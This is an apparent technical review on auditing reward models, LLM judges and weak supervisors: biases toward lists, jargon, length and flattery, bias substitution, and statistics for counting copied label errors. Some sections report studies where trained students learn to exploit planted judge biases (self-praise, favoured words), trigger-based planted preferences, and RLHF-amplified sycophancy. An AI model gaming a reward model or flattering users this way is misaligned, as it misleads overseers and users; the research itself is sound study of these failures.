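Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find the source of the biases. When only one answer had a list, it was labeled the better answer 65.5 percent of the time. When only one had jargon, it was labeled better 54.4 percent of the time. In the test pairs, the added attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data. For jargon, though, the models' 47.5 percent is no higher than the rate in the training labels. The models may instead have learned a preference that made sense in the training pairs, where jargon could accompany real expertise, and applied it where the jargon added nothing.

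### Retraining on pairs where the attribute loses

To reduce the biases, the researchers had GPT-4o add the attribute to the rejected answer in training pairs where neither answer had it, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples for each bias. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Attribute | Change in preference for the attribute | Change in disagreement with people |
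|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, so reducing that preference moved them away from the human rate.

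The design of the new pairs makes this kind of overcorrection likely. The losing answer always has the attribute, so a model can learn that lists are a sign of a bad answer. A contrast set in which "not" always means "contradiction" has the same problem. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the list would make lists a less useful sign of a bad answer.

### Putting the attribute on the worse answer

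Another design starts from pairs with a known human preference. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed an attribute from the better answer and added it to the worse one, for seven attributes including length, confident tone and attractive formatting. For five other biases they changed the order of the answers, the surrounding text or the stated identity of the writer. A judge that relies on the attribute should switch to the worse answer. Their main score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong:

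| Judge | Accuracy before the changes | Correct verdicts lost | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B (reward model) | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |

The last column shows why the main score should be read with care. Claude lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, even though the changes were meant to push it toward the wrong answer. Its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, compared with about 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Close calls can flip for many reasons, so an auditor should count flips in both directions before concluding that the attribute caused them.

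A filter may also have made the test easier. For nine of the twelve biases, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the changed pairs and kept only those on which its judgment still matched the original human label. This removes pairs whose quality changed, but it also removes pairs that Gemini misjudged, which may be the ones similar judges are most likely to misjudge.

Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of these biases. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, another 8-billion-parameter reward model, was as accurate as the Skywork model (83.1 percent) but lost 23.3 percent of its correct verdicts, about twice the Skywork model's share.

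### Biases that remain in current reward models

A test that only adds length to worse answers will miss a reward model that penalizes length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in several newer models. The study paired a wrong answer to a math problem with a correct answer of similar length, then with a correct answer more than twice as long, and gave both pairs to five reward models. An older model favored the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long.

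All five models also penalized hedged answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the one without the hedge.

To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model could answer correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it 24 to 63 percent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar problem with freely written responses. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, it compared 64 responses that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

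Real answers can mislead these models too. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collects pairs from human votes in which style and human preference conflict. Five reward models chose the answer that people preferred 33 percent of the time on average, with scores from 20 to 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a model's internal activations that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This reduced the length, hedging and position biases. For flattery, the method could reduce agreement with users' wrong answers only with side effects, such as less agreement with their correct ones.

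### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Removing a bias from a reward model can make the student worse in some other way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this effect *Reward Bias Substitution* and demonstrate it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on the scores of a Skywork reward model, with the reward

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

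where tokens are the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

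Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and flattery showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Confidence probably rose because removing hedges shortens answers, which reduces the penalty, and also raises their scores from reward models. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which might explain some of the lost accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help separate these explanations.

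An auditor who tested only for length would have called this correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the problem goes deeper, because no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The reason is that the result depends on which answers the student tends to write. Training usually penalizes the student for moving away from its starting model, with a strength β, and the ideal result of such training is

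new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose that length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers, with covariance c, and that the reward is linear in both. If a correction removes a reward of w per unit of length, the formula implies

change in average confidence = −wc/β

If the student model's longer answers are more hedged, c is negative and the correction raises confidence, but if they are more confident, it lowers confidence. The test set can't show which case applies because c describes the student's own answers.

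A related mistake is to pool answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. It reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to compare, four of the five models penalized length after the correction. In three of the four, this penalty was stronger than the model's original bias for or against length.

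Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction studies and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different student models, or to pick the best of many answers from each, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers.

### From a judge's bias to a student's behavior

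Most paired tests examine only the judge or reward model, not the student model trained with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a student, Fein and colleagues did not examine whether students learn the biases they measured, and Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a model trained with it. The warnings in such papers that students will exploit these biases are therefore assumptions, though other experiments support them.

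Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained each of two students twice, once with a biased reward model and once with the same model after editing its final scoring layer to reduce its biases. The version trained with the edited model serves much like a control student, although its labels are less biased rather than gold. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the answers for quality (from 1 to 10), needless verbosity and flattery.

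| Student | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Flattery | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward model but by only 11 with the edited one, so most of the growth seems to come from the bias. The original reward model scored only 20 percent on the pairs where style and human preference conflict, the lowest of the five, so models trained with a less biased one may pick up less of the bias.

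Experiments with planted biases show that a student may learn only part of a bias. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), reward models learned to prefer a particular kind of response when a document contained a trigger. This preference measured 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but about 0.08 and 0.12 in the trained students, or 17 to 23 percent as strong. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably explains much of the loss, so reducing the penalty's weight, β, should pass more of the bias to the student.

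A student may also never learn to exploit a judge's bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted four biases in a judge and trained students on two datasets. On both datasets, the students learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain words and for self-praise. But on one dataset they didn't learn to exploit its preference for a certain tone, and on the other they didn't learn to exploit its preference for certain formatting, perhaps because they rarely wrote that way to begin with. This fits the finding in *ErrOPD* that a student trained on its own answers doesn't pick up an error it never makes.

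A judge's preference can affect the student it scores even when the scoring instructions don't mention that preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a preference for harsh answers scored a student's attempts, and the student came to describe itself as harsher. The practical effect was small, with the choices implied by students' answers moving by at most one percentage point across all the preferences tested.

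A bias in weak labels can pass through a reward model to the student trained with it. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that adding a small number of biased pairs (less than 1 percent of the data) to a cleaned preference dataset gave reward models a strong preference for certain formats, which students trained with those reward models readily exploited. Judges can also pick up a bias from other judges. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge fine-tuned on another model's verdicts and comments ranked that model's own answers too highly.

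If a paired test shows that a judge or reward model favors an attribute, an auditor has reason to look for that attribute in the student's answers. Sampling those answers before training shows whether the student already produces the attribute, and so whether reinforcement learning has any examples of it to reward.

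## From a test score to the number of wrong labels

To turn a diagnostic score into a number of wrong labels, an auditor has to combine it with facts about the label pool:

wrong labels = pool size × share of items with the shortcut × share of those that are counterexamples × error rate on counterexamples

A program can usually find the items that contain the shortcut, but finding the counterexamples among them requires gold labels. The diagnostic set estimates only the last factor.

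MultiNLI has gold labels for its whole training set, so it can serve as a worked example. Zhang and Pavlick counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise (*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*).

| Gold label | Pairs | Pairs with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 130,541 | 2,139 |
| Neutral | 130,573 | 69 |
| Contradiction | 130,608 | 172 |
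| Total | 391,722 | 2,380 |

A supervisor that always follows the overlap rule and makes no other mistakes mislabels 69 + 172 = 241 pairs in the pool. Its labels are therefore 99.94 percent accurate, but it would get every non-entailment pair in HANS wrong.

Those 241 errors also remove every counterexample to the rule, so the student sees 2,380 pairs with full overlap, all labeled "entailment". In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models depend on such rare examples. They removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap from MultiNLI before fine-tuning. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and most models were close to chance once 6.4 percent of the data was gone. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Mislabeling a counterexample should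 do at least as much harm as removing it, because the wrong label also supports the rule. But 6.4 percent is well over 10,000 pairs, most of them with only partial overlap, so the experiment doesn't show what losing 241 pairs would do.

The count depends on the definition of overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 261 counterexamples in the same training set, and Tu and colleagues found 727, probably because their programs treat punctuation, capitals or word endings differently. An auditor should use one definition for both the diagnostic set and the pool. Otherwise, the error rate measured on the diagnostic set may not apply to the examples counted in the pool.

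The error rate may not carry over to the pool either. McCoy and colleagues found 261 counterexamples in MultiNLI, and a supervisor that also uses the negation shortcut described earlier would label 133 of them correctly. It could therefore fail on every non-entailment pair in HANS and still mislabel only 128 pairs in MultiNLI.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, ran into this problem with a program that looks for words such as *not*, *every* and *most*, which change what follows from a sentence. On a benchmark built to test such words, the program wrongly flagged 42.8 percent of the examples in the ordinary class. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 42.8 percent of 3,113 hypotheses from standard NLI datasets, but it flagged only 17.8 percent. Part of the gap arose because the benchmark classifies one position in a sentence, while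 the program classifies the whole sentence. Choi therefore remeasured the program's errors by hand on the data where it would be used.

### Checking labels that already exist

An auditor can't always run the supervisor on new examples. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or the labels may have come from people who have left. The audit then has to start from the pool:

1. Write a program that finds the items with the shortcut.
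2. Keep those whose weak label is the one the shortcut predicts. A pair with full overlap and the label "not entailment" may be wrong, but the overlap rule didn't cause the error.
3. Draw a random sample of these and have experts label it without seeing the weak labels.
4. Multiply the share of wrong labels by the number of items kept in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for items that have the same weak label but not the shortcut.

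In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 pairs, 3,000 have full overlap, and 2,900 of those have the weak label "entailment". Experts relabel 300 of the 2,900 and find 60 errors, or 20 percent. This implies about 580 wrong labels among the 2,900, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 450 to 700. If 5 percent of the "entailment" labels for pairs without full overlap are also wrong, about 145 of the 580 errors would probably have occurred without the shortcut, which leaves about 435 attributable to it.

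If the "not entailment" labels on the other 100 overlapping pairs are mostly right, the pool contained about 680 counterexamples and the supervisor mislabeled 85 percent of them. The auditor can compare that error rate with the supervisor's score on a diagnostic set, if one exists.

Letting an automatic error detector choose which items the experts see finds more errors per hour. But Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise against estimating an error rate this way, because the selected items aren't representative. Random sampling within the flagged items avoids this problem.

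Choi's hand check shows how to combine samples from groups of different sizes. Choi sampled the rarer classes more heavily and judged whether each hypothesis really contained one of the words the program looks for. In one error, the program counted *little* as a quantity when the word only described size.

| Program's classification | Hypotheses | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors in the whole class |
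|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these words | 2,558 | 150 | 1 | 17 |
| Words like *not* or *few* | 402 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| Words like *most* or *only* | 125 | 42 | 4 | 12 |
| Both kinds | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,113 | 300 | 15 | 79 |

Weighting each class by its size gives an estimated 79 errors in 3,113 labels, or 2.5 percent, compared with the unweighted rate of 5 percent from 15 errors in 300 checks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the largest class. Only one error turned up in the checks of that class, but the confidence interval for its total runs from about 3 to 90 errors. An auditor with money for another hundred checks should use it on that class.

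### How many items to relabel

Checking a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. For a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5 percent, Klie and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points from 100 checks and 2.75 points from 200. They recommend exact intervals over the usual normal approximation, which works poorly when errors are rare.

If the experts find no errors at all, the exact upper limit is simple. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. With n independent items and 95 percent confidence, the true rate is at most

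1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this is 0.99 percent. The shortcut 3/n gives almost the same answer.

The usefulness of that limit depends on where the 300 items came from. One percent of the whole MultiNLI training set is about 3,900 labels, or 16 times the number of overlap counterexamples (241). A random sample of 300 pairs would have an 83 percent chance of containing none of those counterexamples. If the 300 items instead came from the 2,380 pairs with full overlap, the same result would mean that at most about 24 of those pairs have wrong labels.

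Sometimes the auditor needs only a decision, such as whether to relabel all the flagged items. For this, Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. The auditor sets an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then checks items one at a time until there are enough results to accept or reject the labels. In a simulation with limits of 1 and 3 percent, the method needed an average of 92 checks on a dataset of names in news text, where 6.4 percent of sentences contained a label error. A sample of fixed size needed 585. On film reviews with 2 percent errors, which lies between the limits, the method needed 462 checks compared with 682. It saves the most checks when the labels are clearly good or clearly bad.

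### Comparing two students on the same errors

Once the wrong labels are known, the question is whether the student copied them, which takes a control student trained on gold labels. These are hypothetical results for 800 supervisor errors:

| | Control student repeats the error | Control student avoids it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly trained student repeats the error | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Weakly trained student avoids it | 50 | 250 | 300 |
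| Total | 300 | 500 | 800 |

The standard test for such a table is McNemar's. It uses only the 300 errors that one student repeats and the other avoids. If the two students were equally likely to repeat errors, these should split about evenly, but the split is 250 to 50:

z = (250 − 50) / √(250 + 50) ≈ 11.5

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level, so chance in the choice of items can't explain this difference. The copying is 200 / 800, or 25 percentage points, with a standard error of

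√(250 + 50 − 200²/800) / 800 ≈ 2.0 points

and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 to 29 points. Treating the two students' scores as if they came from different items would give a standard error of 2.4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing "free", because models tend to find the same questions hard and the comparison cancels out that shared difficulty.

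In small audits, the version of the test needs to be chosen with a little more care. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios. The exact version was too cautious, and its false-alarm rate was often below 3 percent when it should have been near 5. They recommend the formula above or the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For a split of 7 to 1, the formula gives p = 0.034, the mid-p version 0.039 and the exact test 0.070.

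An auditor can also work out the number of errors needed in advance. If d is the share of supervisor errors on which the students differ and δ is the smallest amount of copying worth detecting, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With d = 0.375, as in the table, detecting 10 points of copying takes about 290 supervisor errors and detecting 5 points takes about 1,170. If the supervisor errs on 80 percent of counterexamples, the diagnostic set must contain about 360 or 1,460 of them.

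Testing many sentence patterns separately produces false alarms. With fifteen independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54 percent even if the student copied nothing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers corrections for this, including Holm's method. With fifteen tests, Holm's method counts the smallest p-value as significant if it is below 0.05/15, the next if it is below 0.05/14, and so on until one fails.

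### Many items from few templates

All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but the pairs from one HANS template differ only in their words. A model that misreads the pattern therefore tends to get nearly all of them wrong.

BERT's accuracy on the five non-entailment templates for lexical overlap was 0, 25, 18, 39 and 0 percent, an average of 16.4. If the 5,000 pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 points. If the five templates are a sample of the many ways to write such sentences, the standard error comes from the spread of the five scores and is 7.5 points, about the same as for 24 independent pairs. The 0.5-point error is correct if only these five patterns matter, but a label pool will contain others.

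Template sets are an extreme case, but the problem is common. Miller found that standard errors that allow for related questions were 3 times as large as ordinary ones on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages. On another reading test, the two differed by only 10 percent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

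The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. The auditor draws templates at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each one drawn, recalculates the amount of copying, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. *evalci* has a function for this, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does the same with paraphrases of a question. In a contrast set, each group is an original item with all its edits.

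Resampling can't make up for having only five templates, because five scores give a poor estimate of how much scores vary across templates. Fifty templates with 20 pairs each take more work to write than one template with 1,000, but they reveal far more about the supervisor.

### Several training runs

The paired test compares only two trained models, so it can't separate the effect of the weak labels from random variation between training runs, however many items it uses. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.1 points on MultiNLI and 3.4 on HANS.

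In the hundred BERT runs described earlier, the standard deviation on lexical overlap was 12 points. If the share of repeated errors varies as much, the difference between one student and one control student has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or 17 points. The 25 points of copying in the table would then be 1.5 standard deviations from zero, despite a z of 11.5 in the paired test. With five students of each kind, the standard error falls to the 7.6 points calculated earlier for HANS, and 25 points would be hard to attribute to chance. The auditor should compare the five students' percentages with the five control students' percentages, rather than pool thousands of answers as if each were a separate experiment.

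All ten students should also train for the same number of epochs. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on MultiNLI leveled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

### Disputed gold labels

Relabeling helps only if the new labels are better than the old ones, and people often disagree about NLI labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 1,599 MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. For 31.8 percent of these pairs, the most common new label differed from the official one. These differences alone affect 5.1 percent of the development set the pairs came from, more than 80 times the share of training labels that the overlap rule would make wrong.

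In one pair from SNLI, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label was "entailment", by three votes to two. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neutral".

Some disagreements are mistakes and others are legitimate differences in reading. To separate them, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) had four annotators label 500 such low-agreement pairs and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who wrote them. They stood by 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89 percent. After the researchers dropped the labels that nobody stood by, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so a large part of the disagreement was not due to carelessness.

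Adding annotators reduces only some kinds of labeling error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split this error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting habits of the annotator, and passing causes such as fatigue, and found evidence of all three in the same 500 pairs. A majority vote can average out habits and fatigue, but it can't correct items that nearly everyone gets wrong, which may include shortcut counterexamples. Crowdworkers were 77 percent accurate on the HANS non-entailment pairs. A majority vote of three would be 87 percent accurate if their errors were independent, and less accurate if they tended to get the same sentences wrong. Even 87 percent is below the linguists' average on HANS, so a few experts are a better choice here than many crowdworkers.

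As with contrast sets, wrong gold labels distort the error count most when the supervisor's errors are rare. In a sample of 300 labels with 5 real errors, an expert who is wrong 3 percent of the time will dispute about 9 correct labels, nearly tripling the number of apparent errors. A second expert should therefore label the disputed items from scratch.

Errors in the test labels affect comparisons between students less. If 80 of the 800 supervisor errors in the table were really correct labels, and both students gave those correct answers too, all 80 would be in the cell where both repeat the "error". The split of 250 to 50 would stay the same, and the true copying would be (250 − 50) / 720, or 28 points instead of 25. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across ten well-known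 test sets, but found that correcting them on two image sets didn't change how models ranked.

For counting errors, a small clean test set is better than a large one with doubtful labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabeled subsets of fifteen benchmarks to remove mistakes and ambiguity. Researchers had largely abandoned these benchmarks as solved, assuming that the remaining failures were label errors, but models still failed on some items in the cleaned subsets.

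An auditor can't predict from grammar which items will be disputed. Choi found that negation, quantifiers and similar features explained only a few percent of the variation in how much annotators disagreed. The practical approach is to get at least two expert labels for every sampled item and report a range. If 300 relabeled items include 12 clear errors and 9 on which the experts disagree, the error rate in the sample is between 4 and 7 percent, before any margin for sampling error.

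## Running the tests on supervisor and student together

Few published experiments score a supervisor, its student and a control student on the same diagnostic set. The closest are an NLI experiment scored on HANS, a study of weak supervision on grouped images, and several studies of distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's outputs.

### HANS scores after training on a sibling model's data

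In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic training data to strengthen the word-overlap shortcut. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B on MultiNLI to write new examples, each with a premise and a hypothesis that matched a given label. They trained another copy of the same model, the student, on these examples.

The generator is an unusual weak supervisor, because it writes inputs to fit a label instead of labeling existing inputs. A label is wrong if the pair doesn't fit it. Zhang and Pavlick kept every example in the right format without checking the labels. They then varied:

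- how many MultiNLI pairs the student had already trained on (none, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or all 391,722)
- how many pairs they added (18,020, 36,040 or 73,080, with equal numbers of each label)
- where the added pairs came from (a random sample of the generated pairs, a sample selected to obey the overlap rule, or MultiNLI itself)

In the selected sample, every entailment pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. The students given more MultiNLI pairs were the controls, since they had the same starting point and the same amount of added data.

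Random synthetic data raised MultiNLI accuracy for students that had seen little of MultiNLI, and large enough samples worked about as well as real data. Accuracy on HANS did not fall consistently. Only the student that had started with 20,000 pairs showed the pattern Zhang and Pavlick expected, in which MultiNLI accuracy rose while HANS accuracy fell. The student that had started with all of MultiNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of data. In most settings, though, real pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than synthetic pairs did.

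The selected sample had a much clearer effect. Accuracy on the HANS counterexamples to the overlap rule fell toward zero during training.

Counts of pairs with full overlap help explain the difference:

| Label | MultiNLI | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,139 (1.64%) | 24,360 (3.85%) |
| Neutral | 69 (0.05%) | 690 (0.12%) |
| Contradiction | 172 (0.13%) | 1,504 (0.24%) |

Full overlap was more than twice as common in the generated pairs as in MultiNLI, but it predicted entailment only slightly better. About 92 percent of the overlapping generated pairs were labeled entailment, compared with 90 percent in MultiNLI. At these rates, the largest random sample contained about 940 pairs that support the overlap rule and 90 that contradict it. The selected sample of the same size contained 24,360 supporting pairs and no contradicting ones.

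The experiment therefore compares a mild version of the shortcut with an extreme one. A supervisor that follows the overlap rule would still label many pairs without overlap as entailments, but in the selected sample, a student could fit every label just by checking for overlap. It is still unknown how much a student copies the shortcut between these extremes.

Selection also didn't change any labels. Leaving out the counterexamples was enough to teach the shortcut, even where the remaining labels were right. So an auditor who filters weak labels for quality should count the counterexamples that remain.

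The main limitation is that the generator and the student were equally strong. A stronger student might have corrected some of the generator's errors, and two copies of one model may share weaknesses from pretraining. Nobody checked the generated labels, so it is also unclear how many false entailments the student learned from.

### Two minority shares

Liu and colleagues did study stronger students, in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They call the inputs on which the shortcut misleads the minority group, and ask how a student's gain depends on two quantities:

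- η_ℓ, the minority share in the gold-labeled data that trained the supervisor
- η_u, the minority share in the label pool

A third quantity, η_t, is the minority share in the test set.

In their theory, each label is a number that depends on core features, such as the shape of a bird, plus random noise. Group features, such as the background, have a different average in the minority group. The supervisor and student can both represent the correct answer exactly, but both mix core features with group features, and the supervisor may use more group features than the student. The supervisor makes errors because it learns from a limited number of noisy labels.

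The theorems give each model's excess error, which is its mean squared error minus the part due to noise in the test labels. They hold in the limit where the number of core features, the number of gold labels and the pool size grow in proportion.

Theorem 1: supervisor's error = c × [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ²]

Theorem 2: student's error = c × [p_TS + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² / σ²] + a term that shrinks as the pool grows

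Here c is the variance of the label noise times the number of core features per gold label, and p_T is one plus the number of group features the supervisor uses. The vectors μ_T and μ_S are the differences between the two groups' averages in the supervisor's and the student's representations, and σ² is the variance of a group feature within a group. The matrix Ξ measures how similar the two models' group features are. If they are unrelated, Ξ is zero and p_TS is 1; p_TS rises as they become more similar.

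In both formulas, the first term in the brackets comes from label noise and the second from differences between the minority shares. If η_u equals η_ℓ and the pool is large, the student does at least as well as its supervisor, and its advantage grows as the two models' features become less similar. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than its supervisor, no matter how large the pool is.

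### A case where the test mix changes the verdict

Suppose the models' group features are unrelated, p_T is 2 and the squared separation ‖μ_T‖²/σ² is 20. The supervisor learned from data with a minority share of 0.4, and the pool has a share of 0.1. Leaving out the common factor c and the small last term, the theorems give:

| Test items | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Half minority | 2 + 0.1² × 20 = 2.2 | 1 + 0.3² × 20 = 2.8 |
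| Minority only | 2 + 0.6² × 20 = 9.2 | 1 + 0.3² × 20 = 2.8 |

The student does worse than its supervisor on the balanced test but much better on minority items alone. Which of the two looks better therefore depends on the test mix, so it is safer to report each group separately.

However, these numbers can't be averages over two groups. If the supervisor's error is 9.2 on minority items, it must be at least 4.6 on a test set that is half minority, even if the supervisor is perfect on the other half, but the formula gives 2.2. The formulas assume that a larger minority share moves every input's group features part of the way toward the minority average, whereas in a real test set each input belongs to one group or the other.

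The case can be recalculated with two separate groups. Let t be the supervisor's single group feature, with variance 1 in each group and an average of 0 in the majority and √20 in the minority. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages of t and t² in the supervisor's training data, ordinary least squares gives it an error proportional to

(m₂ − 2m₁t + t²) / (m₂ − m₁²)

on an input with feature t. Averaging this over each group gives the supervisor's errors below. For the student, t is replaced by its average in the pool, assuming that the student's own group feature doesn't distinguish the groups.

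| Test items | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Half minority | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Minority only | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The student is now better on every mix, so the predicted failure disappears in this case. Its gain still depends on the mix, from 0.4 on the majority to 1.1 on the minority. Experiments are therefore needed to show that mismatched shares hurt real students.

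In both versions, comparing the student's error on minority and majority items would not reveal a problem, because the error is the same on both. Yet nearly all of that error comes from the weak labels, since a control student trained on gold labels for a large pool would have almost no excess error.

### When a balanced pool makes the student worse

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on image classification with five pretrained models, which they combined into ten supervisor–student pairs. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only a final classification layer. The test sets were balanced across groups, and the datasets were:

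- Waterbirds, with a minority share of 5 percent in the original training data
- BFFHQ, the set of young and old faces, with 0.5 percent
- ImageNet-9, with Mixed-Same images as the skewed data (0 percent) and Mixed-Rand images as the balanced data
- BG-COCO, which they made by combining cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes, with 5 percent

For each pair, the supervisor stayed fixed while the minority share in the pool increased. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the predicted direction, first for average accuracy and then for worst-group accuracy. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

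| Dataset | Supervisor trained on balanced data: gain rose | Supervisor trained on skewed data: gain fell |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 and 10 | 7 and 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 and 9 | 8 and 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 and 10 | 8 and 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | 9 |

The last column is surprising because balancing the groups is a standard remedy for shortcuts. The supervisor and the test set stayed the same, so a smaller gain means the student became less accurate.

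One likely reason is that a biased supervisor mislabels minority images more often, so adding them to the pool raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a supervisor is 95 percent accurate on the majority and 60 percent accurate on the minority. In a pool that is 5 percent minority, 6.75 percent of the labels are wrong. In a balanced pool, 22.5 percent are wrong, and most of the errors follow the shortcut.

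Adding counterexamples to the pool therefore helps only if their labels are right. If the supervisor fails on a group, the auditor should correct the supervisor or obtain gold labels for that group before adding more examples from it.

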